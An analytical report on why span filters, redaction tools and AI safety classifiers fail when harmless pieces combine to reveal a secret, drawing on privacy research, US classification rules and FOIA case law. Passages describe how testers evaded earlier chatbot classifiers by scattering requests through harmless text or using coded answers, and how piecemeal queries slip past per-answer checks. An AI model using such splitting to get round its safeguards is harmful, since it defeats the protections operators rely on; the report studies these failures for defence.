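# Why span-level redaction and filtering fail against aggregation of innocuous information

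## How span filters work and why combinations escape them

A span filter inspects text piece by piece and removes or blocks the pieces that look sensitive. It judges each piece, or span, on its own, whether the span is a single word or a whole message. Hospitals use span filters to strip names from patient notes before researchers see them, companies screen prompts with them before sending the prompts to an outside language model, and AI developers use them to stop models from answering questions on dangerous subjects. The protected information may be a person's identity, a state secret or hazardous technical knowledge.

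All of these uses rest on the assumption that the secret is in a particular piece of the text, so removing that piece protects it. This is true for a password, but not when a reader can work out the secret from several pieces that each look harmless. Government lawyers have long made this argument about official secrets, calling it mosaic theory, and statisticians have found the same problem in records about people.

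Most of the vocabulary comes from privacy. A direct identifier names or reaches one person by itself, such as a full name, a phone number or an email address. An indirect identifier, or quasi-identifier, is a detail that many people share, such as a birth date or an occupation, but that can single someone out in combination with others. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives the example of a street camera in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Many of the people in view wear black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit has a dog, so the two details single that person out only when combined.

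Someone watching the camera would still need auxiliary information to find out who the person is. Auxiliary information is whatever the reader already knows, or can look up, and can combine with the released material. The EDPB tells organisations to consider how likely a reader is to obtain such information and what it would cost. Some details identify a person only when combined with it. *LeakageBench* (2026), a test of redaction in document images, puts reference numbers and similar codes in a separate group because they can look innocuous on the page but still be used to look up records in an organisation's registers.

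### What each stage removes

Suppose the organiser of an amateur orchestra wants a chatbot to summarise the members' messages, and runs each message through a redaction tool first. One (invented) message is this:

> Hello, Marta Solberg here (marta.s@example.org, 555-0142). I'm a vet in Eastmere, we moved from Norway in the spring, and with twin boys at home I can only make cello practice on Thursdays. Could Jonas ring me?

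| Stage | What it looks for | What it removes here |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Strings with a fixed shape | The email address and the phone number |
| Named-entity recognition | Names of people, and of places if the operator asks for them | "Marta Solberg" and "Jonas"; "Eastmere" and "Norway" only under a strict setting |
| Language-model redaction | Whatever a written instruction describes | Usually the same items, including versions with odd spelling or layout |
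| Input and output classifiers | Requests or answers that break a content policy | Nothing |

Pattern matching is the oldest of these. An engineer specifies the shape of an identifier, such as ten digits with optional dashes, and the program replaces every string of that shape. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs for cleaning text before a language-model call and found that pattern matching took only a fifth of a millisecond per document. Patterns don't catch names, because a name has no fixed shape. On a set of synthetic résumés, the pattern-only design removed the applicant's name, which the system already had on file, but left in the name of every referee.

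Named-entity recognition fills that gap. A recognition model learns from labelled examples which words in a sentence name a person, a place or an organisation. Microsoft's Presidio, which *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes as the current state of practice in companies, combines such a model with patterns. OpenAI's Privacy Filter does both jobs with one small model. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The model reads the text once and scores every token (a word or part of a word) against 33 labels. One label is for ordinary text, and the other 32 cover eight categories of sensitive span. Each category has four labels, which mark where a span begins, continues and ends, or that it is one token long. A second procedure then picks the best-scoring sequence of labels that forms complete spans, and the software replaces each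 span with a placeholder. The categories are names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates tied to a person, account numbers, and credentials such as passwords. No category covers occupation, nationality, family or hobbies.

Language-model redaction replaces the fixed list with an instruction, sometimes with a few examples. *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) argues for this approach because language models are better at using context, for example to tell whether "Jordan" is a man or a country. Its formal definition of the task also fits the older tools. The input is a sequence of tokens x₁ to xₙ, some of which lie inside spans of personal information. Output token yᵢ is a placeholder if xᵢ lies inside such a span, and otherwise it is xᵢ. The surrounding words may help determine whether a token belongs to a span, but the definition does not take into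 account what the surviving tokens reveal together. Some recent tools are no longer span filters in this strict sense, such as the methods in *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a test of anonymization tools, that repeatedly reword a text against a simulated attacker.

Much of the information that survives redaction is kept deliberately so that the text remains useful. Yashwant and colleagues keep the city, state and employer in their résumés, reasoning that a city and state do not identify a person on their own. Their redacted sample still describes a warehouse associate in Memphis who has worked as a forklift operator for a named company since 2021. Privacy Filter's training policy also tends to preserve context that is not strongly linked to a person, and de Bourcy and colleagues warn users not to treat the output as anonymous. Changing the placeholder does not remove the surrounding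 context. *Redakto* (Saha, Röhr and Bießmann, 2026) shows one clinical sentence under three masking styles (a category label, a random string, a row of Xs), and under all three the reader still learns that the patient is a woman with facial pain.

People disagree about what more the tools should remove. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) had 85 participants redact documents and compared the results with reference labels. Agreement was 89.4% on details that must always be removed and 47.7% on details whose sensitivity depends on context. The paper's scoring formula therefore gives no credit, in most documents, for removing context-dependent details, so a tool can leave them all in and still earn a perfect score.

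Classifiers around a chatbot work on larger spans and block text instead of redacting it. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, distinguishes guard models that check a finished answer from those that check it token by token as it is generated. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses a language model to write a short policy label for each user prompt. In *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, an input check admits or rejects the request, an output check releases or blocks the answer, and the software processes each request independently. Marta's message passes because it breaks no content policy.

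Widening the span helps up to a point. Anthropic's earlier classifiers judged requests and answers separately, and testers got past them by scattering a request through a long harmless text, or by having the model answer in coded wording that made sense only alongside the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer in the context of the conversation, and testers then found serious holes less than half as often per attempt. But the new classifier still judges one conversation at a time, so it can't take into account pieces that a person collects in other conversations or from other places.

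### Missed spans and aggregation failures

The filter can fail on the orchestra message in two ways. If Marta had written her address as "marta dot s at example dot org" and the tool had left it in, that would be a missed span, a detection failure in which the filter fails to remove something its own rules cover. An aggregation failure can happen even when the tool removes every name and contact detail as its rules require. A reader in Eastmere who knows of a Norwegian vet with twins can still identify the cellist by combining the remaining details, even though the filter handled each one correctly under its rules.

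Missed spans are common. In a test on criminal case files, *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) found that Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of cases and Presidio in 71.3%. Better models, more training data and local tuning can all reduce these misses. This report is about aggregation failure because it would occur even with a perfect detector.

EU law obliges Alphabet, Google's parent company, to share search data with rival search engines. In July 2026 the European Commission set out how Alphabet must first alter the data to protect users against re-identification (linking a record to the person it concerns) while keeping the data useful. A central measure tests queries one component at a time. In a test of this kind, as slides from the Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026) show, the software splits a query at the spaces, looks up each word in a list of words that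 enough people have searched for, and drops the query if any word is missing. The test blocks a query that contains someone's password but passes any query made up of common words, whatever those words reveal together. In the Commission's version, a word or name is listed if it appeared in queries from at least 50 signed-in users over 13 months.

In *Anonymous in Name Only*, Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) examined six months of Irish search data after this filtering. Nearly 18% of the queries were still unique. When the location, language and device type that accompany each query were included, 24% of the records were unique, and adding the day of the search raised this to about 44%. They also found names, email addresses and phone numbers that the detector had missed because people had typed them in irregular ways.

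Sources disagree about how much the first set of figures proves. Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable*, a legal blog post, defends testing the components of a query separately, because Google's preferred threshold on the whole query left a dataset of little practical value. Its title is also fair, since most one-off queries reveal nothing about who typed them, and the Commission reasons that an attacker is unlikely to know the exact words of somebody's search in advance. Sánchez and colleagues reply that they re-identified dozens of private individuals. But many of those cases relied on names or address codes that the detector should have caught, so they are better evidence of missed spans than of aggregation. A set of queries in rare languages is clearer evidence of aggregation. Sánchez and colleagues attributed these queries to one traveller or a small group because the language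 and the day coincided, and compiled a fairly detailed profile from them.

### Two calculations

Field evidence of this kind always leaves room to say that a better detector would have helped. Arithmetic does not.

Suppose the secret in a treasure hunt is one bit, which is 0 if the treasure is to the left and 1 if it is to the right. The organiser tosses a fair coin and writes the result, 0 or 1, on one card. On a second card she writes the exclusive-or of the coin and the secret, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. The two cards are therefore equally likely to read 0 and 0 or 1 and 1 if the treasure is to the left, and equally likely to read 0 and 1 or 1 and 0 if it is to the right.

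The first card shows the result of a coin toss, so it doesn't help a player find the treasure on its own. The second card doesn't help on its own either, because it shows a 1 half the time whether the treasure is on the left or the right. A player with both cards knows where the treasure is, because the cards match if it is on the left and differ if it is on the right.

A filter in the player's place inspects one card at a time and has to stop the cards that give away the secret. Individually, the cards from "left" games and "right" games are statistically identical, so no amount of training data or computing power lets the filter do better than chance. It can block every card or accept the leak. Inspecting two or three cards at once doesn't help, because the organiser can use more of them. With n cards, she fills in n − 1 by coin toss and writes the exclusive-or of all the tosses and the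 secret on the last. Any n − 1 cards are then purely random, but the full set reveals the secret. The cards don't have to look like code. The first could read either "follow the sign at the gate" or "do the opposite of the sign at the gate", and the sign could point left or right.

Someone has to build shares like these deliberately, which makes the example an extreme one. Ordinary facts behave differently: each gives away a little. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether Marta wrote an unsigned text, and about a million people could have written it. Before reading, the odds that it was Marta are one to a million. Bayes' rule gives the effect of each fact in the text:

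new odds = old odds × (chance of the fact if it is Marta ÷ chance of the fact if it is someone else)

The ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose each fact is four times as likely if the writer is Marta as if the writer is someone else, which is true of a trait that Marta has and one in four other people share. If the facts are independent, the ratios multiply, so after n facts the odds that the writer is Marta are 4ⁿ to a million.

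| Facts known | Odds multiplied by | Chance that it is Marta |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in a million |
| 1 | 4 | 4 in a million |
| 5 | 1,024 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 8 | 65,536 | about 6% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | about 51% |
| 12 | 16,777,216 | about 94% |

Ten facts raise the investigator's chance from one in a million to about even, and two more make it close to certain. Any one of the ten alone raises it only to about four in a million, so a filter that removed every detail which by itself raised the chance above one in ten thousand would let all ten through. A threshold low enough to catch them would delete everything true of a quarter of the population, leaving little text. Removing any three of the ten does help, lowering the chance to about 1.6%. But the chance depends on how many facts remain, regardless of which ones, and a filter that evaluates each fact separately cannot take that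 number into account.

Scores that count removed details also miss the risk from combinations. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that its own measures weight every category of detail equally, even though gender, age and residence can together re-identify someone when each seems harmless alone.

The calculation assumes that the facts are independent, meaning that once we suppose the writer is Marta, or suppose the writer is someone else, learning one fact tells us nothing about the others. Real facts overlap. If the text mentions a childhood in Norway, a remark about speaking Norwegian adds almost nothing, and multiplying by four again would overstate the evidence. To correct for this, we calculate each ratio given the facts already counted. Dependence can also make facts more informative together than their separate ratios suggest. Each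 treasure card, for example, has a likelihood ratio of exactly one, but the two cards together determine the answer.

The investigator in this example is an inferential adversary, someone who wants to become confident of a conclusion and does not need any single forbidden answer. Ten other facts of the same weight would have worked as well. A list of forbidden facts is a poor defence against such an adversary, who can look for another fact when one is blocked.

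### The model as source and as assembler

A language model can take part in an aggregation failure in two ways, and the defences differ.

In one case, the model is the source. The adversary asks it separately which vets practise in Eastmere, who joined the orchestra this year, and which of the town's clubs have Norwegian members. Each answer passes the output classifier because it is ordinary local information. The adversary then combines the answers, perhaps by hand. However, every answer passes through the operator's system, so an operator who logs requests could in principle judge them together, at least while they come from one account.

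In the other case, the adversary already holds the pieces, such as the redacted message, a clinic's staff page and a concert programme, and asks a model to put them together. Krčo and colleagues use a model in this way to test redaction tools. It reads the redacted text and guesses the attributes of the person described. The person counts as re-identified if the model recovers a direct identifier, or if it recovers only indirect ones that fewer than five people share, as estimated from US census data. This happens after redaction is finished, and the publisher cannot choose which model reads the text. If the adversary runs a downloaded model on a private machine, no operator can refuse the request. The publisher can control only how much detail the text contains when it is released.

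A model with web search can fill both roles in one request by fetching the staff page and the programme and comparing them with the message.

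## Defining the secret: when unclassified pieces make a classified whole

Anyone judging a filter must first write down what it protects. The secret is better defined as a conclusion a reader could reach, with the level of confidence that would count as a leak, than as the usual list of names, phone numbers or project code words. A list is easy to program, but it covers only the forms in which people expect the secret to appear, and the investigator who wondered about Marta did not need her name in the text. For the orchestra message, the conclusion is "Marta Solberg wrote this", and the publisher might decide that a one-in-ten chance is too much. In the earlier calculation, that limit allows eight facts to stay in the text, because a ninth would raise the chance to about 21%.

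Officials who classify US government documents have argued for decades about when unclassified pieces make a classified whole, because they mark documents one at a time while the facts they protect may be spread over many.

### The compilation rule

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) contains the main rules for US national security secrets. An official may classify information only after determining that its unauthorised disclosure could damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. Describing the damage comes close to stating the secret as a conclusion, because the official usually has to explain what an adversary would learn.

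Section 1.7(e) deals with compilations, which are collections of items gathered into one document or set. Officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship, on two conditions:

1. The relationship meets the order's ordinary standards for classification. It must concern a listed subject, such as military plans or the vulnerabilities of installations, and its disclosure must threaten damage that the official can describe.
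2. The individual items do not otherwise reveal the relationship.

The two treasure cards meet the second condition because the relationship between them is whether they match, and neither card shows that alone. If the treasure's location were a proper subject for classification, an official could classify the pair and leave each card unclassified.

The same wording appeared in the previous order, number 13292, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it reported on Navy instructions of July 2008. In those instructions, the Navy told classifiers to consider compilations because of the volume of data on its networks and websites. The Federation also warned that the practice is prone to misuse because it depends even more on subjective judgement than ordinary classification does.

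Order 13526 was still in force in August 2026. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, wrote in the office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that this order defines the rules. President Trump had earlier told agencies to review their classification policies, but the Freedom of the Press Foundation's report on that instruction still described 13526 as the current order. ISOO's 2026 notice on artificial intelligence also treats it as governing. The notice bars staff from entering classified or controlled information into internet-connected AI systems, but gives no guidance on unclassified items that become revealing in combination.

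The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) requires officials to record their compilation decisions in a classification guide, which other staff use to mark documents. Very few people make original classification decisions. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions in 2017, the last year with figures. They also reported 49 million derivative decisions, in which staff carry over earlier markings or apply a guide, or more than 800 for each original one. If a guide's author overlooks a combination, the staff who apply the guide are unlikely to catch it.

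### The keystone principle

Classifying a document that compiles unclassified facts does not stop someone from collecting the same facts from separate sources. Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, argued against classifying compilations because of this weakness. Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear complex in Tennessee, started from a rule in the Department of Energy's internal guides, sometimes called the keystone principle. It forbids dividing classified information into parts that are all unclassified, counting context as one of the parts. He compared it to a classified photograph cut into puzzle pieces. At least one key piece has to stay classified, so that someone who assembles all the others still cannot see the picture.

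It follows that a collection of correctly unclassified items cannot reveal a secret, so there is no reason to classify the collection. If it does reveal one, an official made a mistake earlier, and the remedy is to classify one or more of the items. Quist's example is a list of the titles of classified Defense Department research projects. The titles were unclassified, but the department began classifying the list because it showed the direction of military research. Quist argued that if the direction was secret, the titles had to be secret too, since an adversary could collect them one by one. He thought that classifying only the list wasted money and damaged the credibility of classification, because everyone could see that it protected nothing. Courts have still sometimes let the government withhold such lists.

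The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear programme before the Department of Energy existed, had tried a different solution in 1950. It told a contractor to give a file of Secret documents Top Secret protection if their contents could be combined into a Top Secret figure. Quist considered this improper. Guarding the file works as long as every copy of the documents stays inside it, which is seldom true of unclassified material.

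Quist distinguished compilations from associations. He defined a compilation as an orderly arrangement of existing material from many sources. An association is a connection that makes ordinary information sensitive, as when unclassified technical data reveals something about a secret programme once a reader knows that the programme uses it. The distinction helps someone building a filter because the connection is itself a fact that the filter can withhold. In Marta's message, the damaging connection is that the vet, the Norwegian and the parent of twins are one person. A town report that counted vets, Norwegians and twins separately would reveal much less.

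Section 1.7(e) blurs this distinction by letting officials classify a compilation because of an association it reveals. This settles who may classify what, but it doesn't resolve Quist's practical objection that the items are still available separately.

Quist accepted that a compiler can add something. Clerks can put together a map of land ownership from public records, or a table of distances between cities, without knowing the subject. But experts add judgement when they choose the reliable figures for a handbook of chemical data, or comment on the accuracy of published results in a review article. Quist would classify such a work if the added judgement is secret in itself, or if joining it to the existing material creates a secret association. The keystone principle then applies to the expert's contribution as it does to any other piece.

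### Adding up zeros

Quist also made an arithmetical argument. Suppose that releasing one item at the Confidential level, the lowest of the three, does 1 unit of damage. Releasing an unclassified item does zero damage by definition. Any number of zeros adds up to zero, so releasing a compilation of unclassified items does no damage either.

The treasure cards are a counterexample to the assumption behind Quist's sum, that the damage D(S) from releasing a set of items S is the total of the damages from releasing each item alone. For the cards, D({1}) = 0 and D({2}) = 0, but D({1, 2}) = 1.

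Elsewhere in the report, Quist recognised that damage does not always add up. He noted that disclosing a hundred codes that all open the same computer system would probably do little more damage than disclosing one, so the whole would do less damage than the sum of its parts. His argument from zeros does not account for the opposite case, in which the whole does more damage than that sum.

His answer to such cases is that somebody wrongly left a piece unclassified. Classifiers, he wrote, must assume a reader who is highly qualified in the field and thoroughly familiar with all related information already issued as unclassified. With that assumption the damage from an item is whatever it adds to the items already released, and the arithmetic works:

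D({1, 2}) = D({1}) + [D({1, 2}) − D({1})] = 0 + 1

The first card is harmless when the organiser releases it. The second is damaging because players already have the first. If she had released them in the other order, the other card would have been the dangerous one. Quist's answer is therefore correct, but because neither card is sensitive on its own, anyone who applies his rule needs a record of what is already public. He does not mention this requirement, and a span filter keeps no such record.

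### Effort as a barrier

Quist's rule may have an exception for compilations that take a great deal of work. Governments classify scientific data that an adversary could obtain by well-known methods if obtaining it would tie up substantial resources. Quist mentions a Manhattan Project guideline that set the threshold at 15 person-years. By analogy, a government might classify a list of public facts that was laborious to compile, so that an adversary would have to repeat the work.

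Quist rejected the exception. He argued that scientific data takes expertise to produce, while a pure compilation takes only time. He pointed out that most US courts give no copyright protection for labour alone, and that trade secret law likewise ignores the effort of rearranging public information. The legal comparison is weak support, because those laws settle which business may profit from a list, not whether the list would help an adversary.

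Automated compiling makes the exception even harder to defend. If a language model can gather the items in an afternoon, classifying the finished list delays an adversary by only an afternoon. But faster compiling also makes old classification errors more serious. Many pieces that the keystone principle would have kept back are probably already public, and they did little harm while nobody had time to find them all. Quist never relied on the search being slow, but agencies that followed his rule imperfectly benefited from it.

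Captain M. Xavier Lugo, who led the Pentagon's task force on generative AI, said in DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* (2024) that unclassified data could add up to something classified even before large language models existed. The new problem, he said, was the models' speed and the amount of information they can reach. He gave the example of maintenance manuals, and of small operational details that together show where a unit will be and when.

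The Pentagon has since acted on this worry. According to the OECD's *Pentagon Removes Public Access to Weapons Testing Reports Over AI-Driven Security Risks* (2026), a machine-written entry in its AI incident database, the Pentagon withdrew 25 years of unclassified weapons-testing reports in case adversaries used AI to turn them into detailed profiles of vulnerabilities. The entry mentions no case of anyone doing so. A proposal covered in CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* would go further and let the defense secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not classified. Both measures restrict the pieces themselves, as Quist recommended, and both are very broad because nobody has to say which conclusion the pieces support.

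Quist's distinction between clerical and expert compiling is also weaker than it was. He thought an expert's selection and comments could justify classification partly because an adversary would need experts to reproduce them, but current models can do some of that work. An official assessment still has an authority that a model's guess lacks, and Lugo doubted whether anyone could trust a model's apparent discovery to be real. An adversary may accept a probable answer, though, or be able to check it by other means.

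### Marking by the paragraph, and the silo puzzle

Order 13526 requires agencies to show which portions of a classified document are classified and which are not. The Defense Department was marking individual paragraphs long before that order, and Quist suspected that this habit explained why the department was so attached to classifying compilations. An official who grades paragraphs in isolation can miss what they reveal together. When someone later reads them side by side and sees the connection, the department needs a theory of compilations to correct its earlier markings. The Department of Energy did not mark its nuclear secrets by paragraph, partly because the right level for one paragraph depends on the others. Quist admitted that this was an oversimplification, and he gave no error rates for the two departments. His account of the mechanism is still convincing, because paragraph marking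 is a span filter that people apply by hand.

Automated classification can have the same problem at the level of whole documents. In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification* (2025), Gelbard and Hamilton trained models to assign a level to declassified government documents, and the best model found over 70% of the Top Secret ones. The task treats each document separately, so even a perfect score would not show what two documents reveal together. According to IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*, the Air Force has asked vendors for similar AI software to assist classification under Executive Order 13526, on the ground that manual classification slows data sharing.

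Quist's notes repeat a puzzle from a 1982 article in a journal for classification managers. Suppose the location of a single missile silo is unclassified, but a list of all 500 locations is classified. How should an official mark a list of 23 silos, or 498, or 499?

Looking at the content does not help, because every location is the same kind of fact. The puzzle has an answer only once someone states which conclusion to protect. The worry is presumably that an adversary could plan an attack on a large part of the force. Protecting only the complete list would not prevent this, because the government could withhold one location and publish the other 499. The danger grows with every published location, so an official has to choose the number k at which it becomes unacceptable. The government can then publish at most k − 1 locations. With k = 23, it can publish 22 and must withhold the other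 478.

The Atomic Energy Commission had reached the same solution in 1959, for shipping and production records that were harmless individually but revealed important totals together. In a bulletin, it told classifiers to mark enough of the records at the higher level that nobody could collect enough lower-level records to reveal the totals. The commission explicitly accepted that records with the same kind of content could then carry different markings, because classification should depend on what a record reveals in combination with other information as well as on its content. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adds in its guidance that the completeness of a list can itself be classified, because a reader who has 500 locations learns more if an official confirms that there are no others.

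Any such count has to include everything a person has read, across all documents. Quist considered a rule under which 100 different Confidential items would add up to one Secret item. An employee cleared only for Confidential material could then read one report with 60 items and another with 50. Neither report would break the rule, but together they would put the employee over the limit. Quist thought this would happen constantly and recommended against the rule.

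### Withholding one piece from every sufficient set

Quist does not explain how to find the key pieces, but the keystone principle can be turned into a procedure:

1. Write the secret as a conclusion, with the readers it concerns and the confidence that counts as a leak.
2. List the pieces that could come out. A piece is a fact, so "9 May" and "the second Saturday in May" may be the same piece.
3. List every sufficient set, meaning every group of pieces from which a well-informed reader could reach the conclusion. The smallest groups are enough, because blocking them also blocks any larger group that contains them.
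4. Withhold at least one piece from every set on the list.

Suppose Marta's orchestra is planning a birthday party for its conductor. He knows that there will be a party, but not when or where, and the players want to keep the venue, a boathouse, from him. He reads the notice board. The orchestra hires halls all over town for rehearsals, so a booking alone tells him little. Six facts might reach the board:

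| Piece | Fact |
|---|---|
| A | The party is on 9 May |
| B | The orchestra's only booking for 9 May is the boathouse |
| C | Guests should arrive by the river path |
| D | The boathouse is the only building on the river path |
| E | The party is at the boathouse, the chapel or the school |
| F | The chapel and the school are closed on 9 May |

The sufficient sets are {A, B}, {C, D} and {A, E, F}. In the third, the conductor learns the date and the three possible venues, then rules out two. Withholding A breaks the first and third sets, and withholding either C or D breaks the second. Two is the minimum number of pieces to withhold, because {A, B} and {C, D} have no member in common.

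Withholding more pieces than the minimum can sometimes leave the notice more useful. If the players need to see the date on the board, A has to stay, and the organisers must withhold three pieces instead of two: B, one of C and D, and one of E and F. There are six ways to break all three sets without withholding anything unnecessary: AC, AD, BCE, BCF, BDE and BDF.

Once the organisers have chosen, say, A and C, an ordinary span filter can remove them. It has to recognise the date of the party and the advice about the river path in any wording. Neither looks like a secret, so a filter that looked for sensitive content would have let both through. People reason about combinations beforehand, when they draw up the filter's rules.

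### Where the procedure breaks down

Some pieces are already public. D is on every map of the town, so the organisers must strike it from the sets. {C, D} becomes {C}, so they must withhold C. If a player has already posted C, that set is empty, and the conductor can work out the venue whatever else the filter removes. The organisers can then only move the party. Governments can rarely change the underlying facts so easily. Under the Defense Department's manual, officials should therefore analyse their ability to protect information, among other things, before they classify it. Under order 13526, an agency may reclassify information that it has declassified and released only if, among other conditions, it can reasonably recover the information without drawing attention to it, which is hard once the information has been on the internet.

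The lists also grow quickly. Twenty pieces form about a million groups, and forty form about a trillion. Checking only groups of up to three pieces reduces the forty-piece case to 10,700, which experts or a language model could work through. But this would miss a secret split over four or more pieces, and the treasure organiser can split the secret that way by using more cards. If a secret depends on quantity, a count can replace the list. For example, the rule "publish no more than 22" covers all of the roughly 10³⁹ ways to choose 23 silos from 500.

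Choosing what to withhold is hard in a different way. Finding the smallest selection that includes a piece from every set is called the hitting-set problem. Even when every set has only two members, this is the same as the vertex-cover problem, which Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. Computer scientists therefore believe that no method solves every large case quickly. But a larger selection still protects the secret if it includes a piece from every set, although it removes more useful text than necessary. A simple way to find one is to withhold the piece that appears in the most unbroken sets, and repeat until no unbroken sets remain. With 1,000 sets, this never withholds more than about seven and a half times the minimum, and often far less.

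Some secrets leak through combinations of unclassified facts that nobody anticipated. Quist believed that most supposed compilation problems arise because the guidance did not include every inference an expert could draw. To include them all, a guide's author would have to know everything relevant that is already public and foresee what others will publish later. Under the Defense Department's manual, officials review their guides every five years, or sooner if policy or the programme itself changes significantly. The manual does not require an earlier review when an outsider publishes a fact that completes one of these combinations.

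## Testing a claim that harmless pieces add up: what the courts have done

An official who withholds a harmless-looking piece of information may have to justify the decision in court if a requester sues. In the United States, many of these disputes arise under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal agencies' records, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 1 covers properly classified national security information.

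The act makes span-level redaction the default by requiring an agency to release any "reasonably segregable portion" of a record after deleting the exempt portions. If three sentences in a ten-page report are secret, the agency must black out those three and release the rest. Agencies use the mosaic theory to argue for withholding the rest too.

In *Florence v. United States Department of Defense* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia applied the default literally. The record was an issue of the Technical Abstract Bulletin, the classified list of unclassified research titles that Quist later used as an example. The Defense Department had rewritten the titles of classified reports so that they could appear as unclassified. Judge June Green ordered the department to release every unclassified entry. She did not decide whether the department had classified the bulletin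 properly, because she thought the segregability rule overrode that question. Under her reasoning, a list of unclassified entries must be released even if the entries would cause harm in combination. According to Quist, the department then released the whole document.

### How the mosaic argument spread

Other judges were already accepting the opposite premise. Victor Marchetti, a former CIA official, wanted to write about the agency. In United States v. Marchetti (1972), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order that he submit his writing for review so that the agency could remove classified information that was not yet public. The court observed that the significance of one item may depend on knowledge of many others, and that judges know too little about intelligence to review classification decisions. The case concerned classified information, but later courts quoted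 the passage when agencies wanted to withhold unclassified pieces.

The mosaic image comes from *Halkin v. Helms*, a 1978 decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued over the interception of their international messages. The National Security Agency (NSA) had put about 1,200 Americans' names on its watch lists over the years. The plaintiffs wanted the NSA to say whether it had acquired their messages, but the government claimed the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence from a lawsuit.

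The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal because the answers could be compared. Suppose a foreign group had contacted ten of the plaintiffs, five by telegram and five by telephone. If the NSA admitted acquiring only messages involving the first five, the group would learn to avoid telegrams. The trial judge had thought enough was already public about the NSA's telegram collection programme for the agency to answer questions about it, but the appeal court disagreed. Without answers, the plaintiffs could not prove the interceptions on which their case depended.

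The Supreme Court adopted the argument in CIA v. Sims (1985). Two requesters wanted the names of the researchers and institutions that had taken part in MKULTRA, a CIA programme on controlling human behaviour. The Court let the CIA withhold the researchers' names under a law protecting intelligence sources, and the institutions' names because a reader might use them to identify the researchers. That inference is simple enough to check, because a university and a research topic may leave very few candidates.

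Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice (2003) involved a much longer inference. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a civil liberties group asked for the names of people the government had detained and their lawyers, and the dates and places of arrest. The government argued that a complete list would show terrorist groups how the investigation was going and which of their members it had missed. The D.C. Circuit accepted this argument two to one, under the exemption for law-enforcement records. Judge David Tatel dissented because he thought the majority had deferred to vague explanations. A terrorist group might also have noticed without the list which of its members had disappeared. Just Security, a legal website, reports that the government has increasingly used the theory against FOIA requests since 2001.

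### Order, quantity and detail

Two disputes over lists of titles show why it matters how the pieces combine. In *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978), heard in the same trial court as *Florence*, Morton Halperin wanted the titles of the council's study and decision memoranda since January 1969. He had worked for the council and helped design the memorandum system. Some titles were classified, but many were not, and the government conceded that releasing a small number of certain titles would do no damage.

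Judge Louis Oberdorfer let the council withhold both lists in full. Officials had said the complete lists would reveal the timing and focus of foreign policy and show foreign spies which documents to look for. The judge saw no way to "slice the list thin enough" to remove the danger and still leave a list. But in a footnote he left Halperin free to ask for any document that gave the unclassified titles in scrambled order. Quist concluded that the chronological order had added information to the titles. If so, the council could have removed that piece of information by scrambling them, although the judge did not think FOIA let a court do this editing. Scrambled titles would still have shown the subjects, which one official had said were revealing too.

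In *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987), the Third Circuit, another appeals court, examined such mechanisms separately. A Quaker organisation had asked for the same kind of bulletins as in *Florence*. The department argued that the entries together revealed the direction of weapons research, and that a project's disappearance from them could mean it had failed or become too secret to list. A foreign government could then concentrate its spying on the projects that had disappeared.

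The Third Circuit accepted that unclassified entries could be withheld on this theory, since a rule that everything unclassified must come out would abolish it. It then identified three ways in which a compilation might reveal a secret, and noted that there could be others. Each suggests a different remedy:

| What reveals the secret | What the agency could do instead of withholding everything |
|---|---|
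| The order in which documents appeared | Remove the dates and anything else that shows the order |
| The number of entries | Release too few for a reader to guess the whole picture |
| Detailed entries on related topics | Remove the summaries and release the titles |

The judges refused to choose a safe number of entries and left that to the department. But they sent the case back because the two sides disagreed about what the bulletins contained. The organisation's expert had read four of the 26 bulletins for 1983 and said very few entries had summaries. A department official reported summaries for 9,083 of 12,334 entries, or 74%, but he had counted them in a computer file that might not match the published bulletins. The court also wanted to know how many entries were already in a public library catalogue. Judge Leonard Garth dissented, arguing that if the titles alone revealed the secret,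 the number of summaries was irrelevant.

By the time the trial court reconsidered the case, the department had replaced the bulletins with a publication that left out some of the information. The organisation's lawyer told Quist that the organisation had cited this as proof that the old bulletins could be redacted too, but that the court still refused to release them. The refusal is hard to reconcile with the segregability rule, because the department had by then shown that a useful index could omit the sensitive details.

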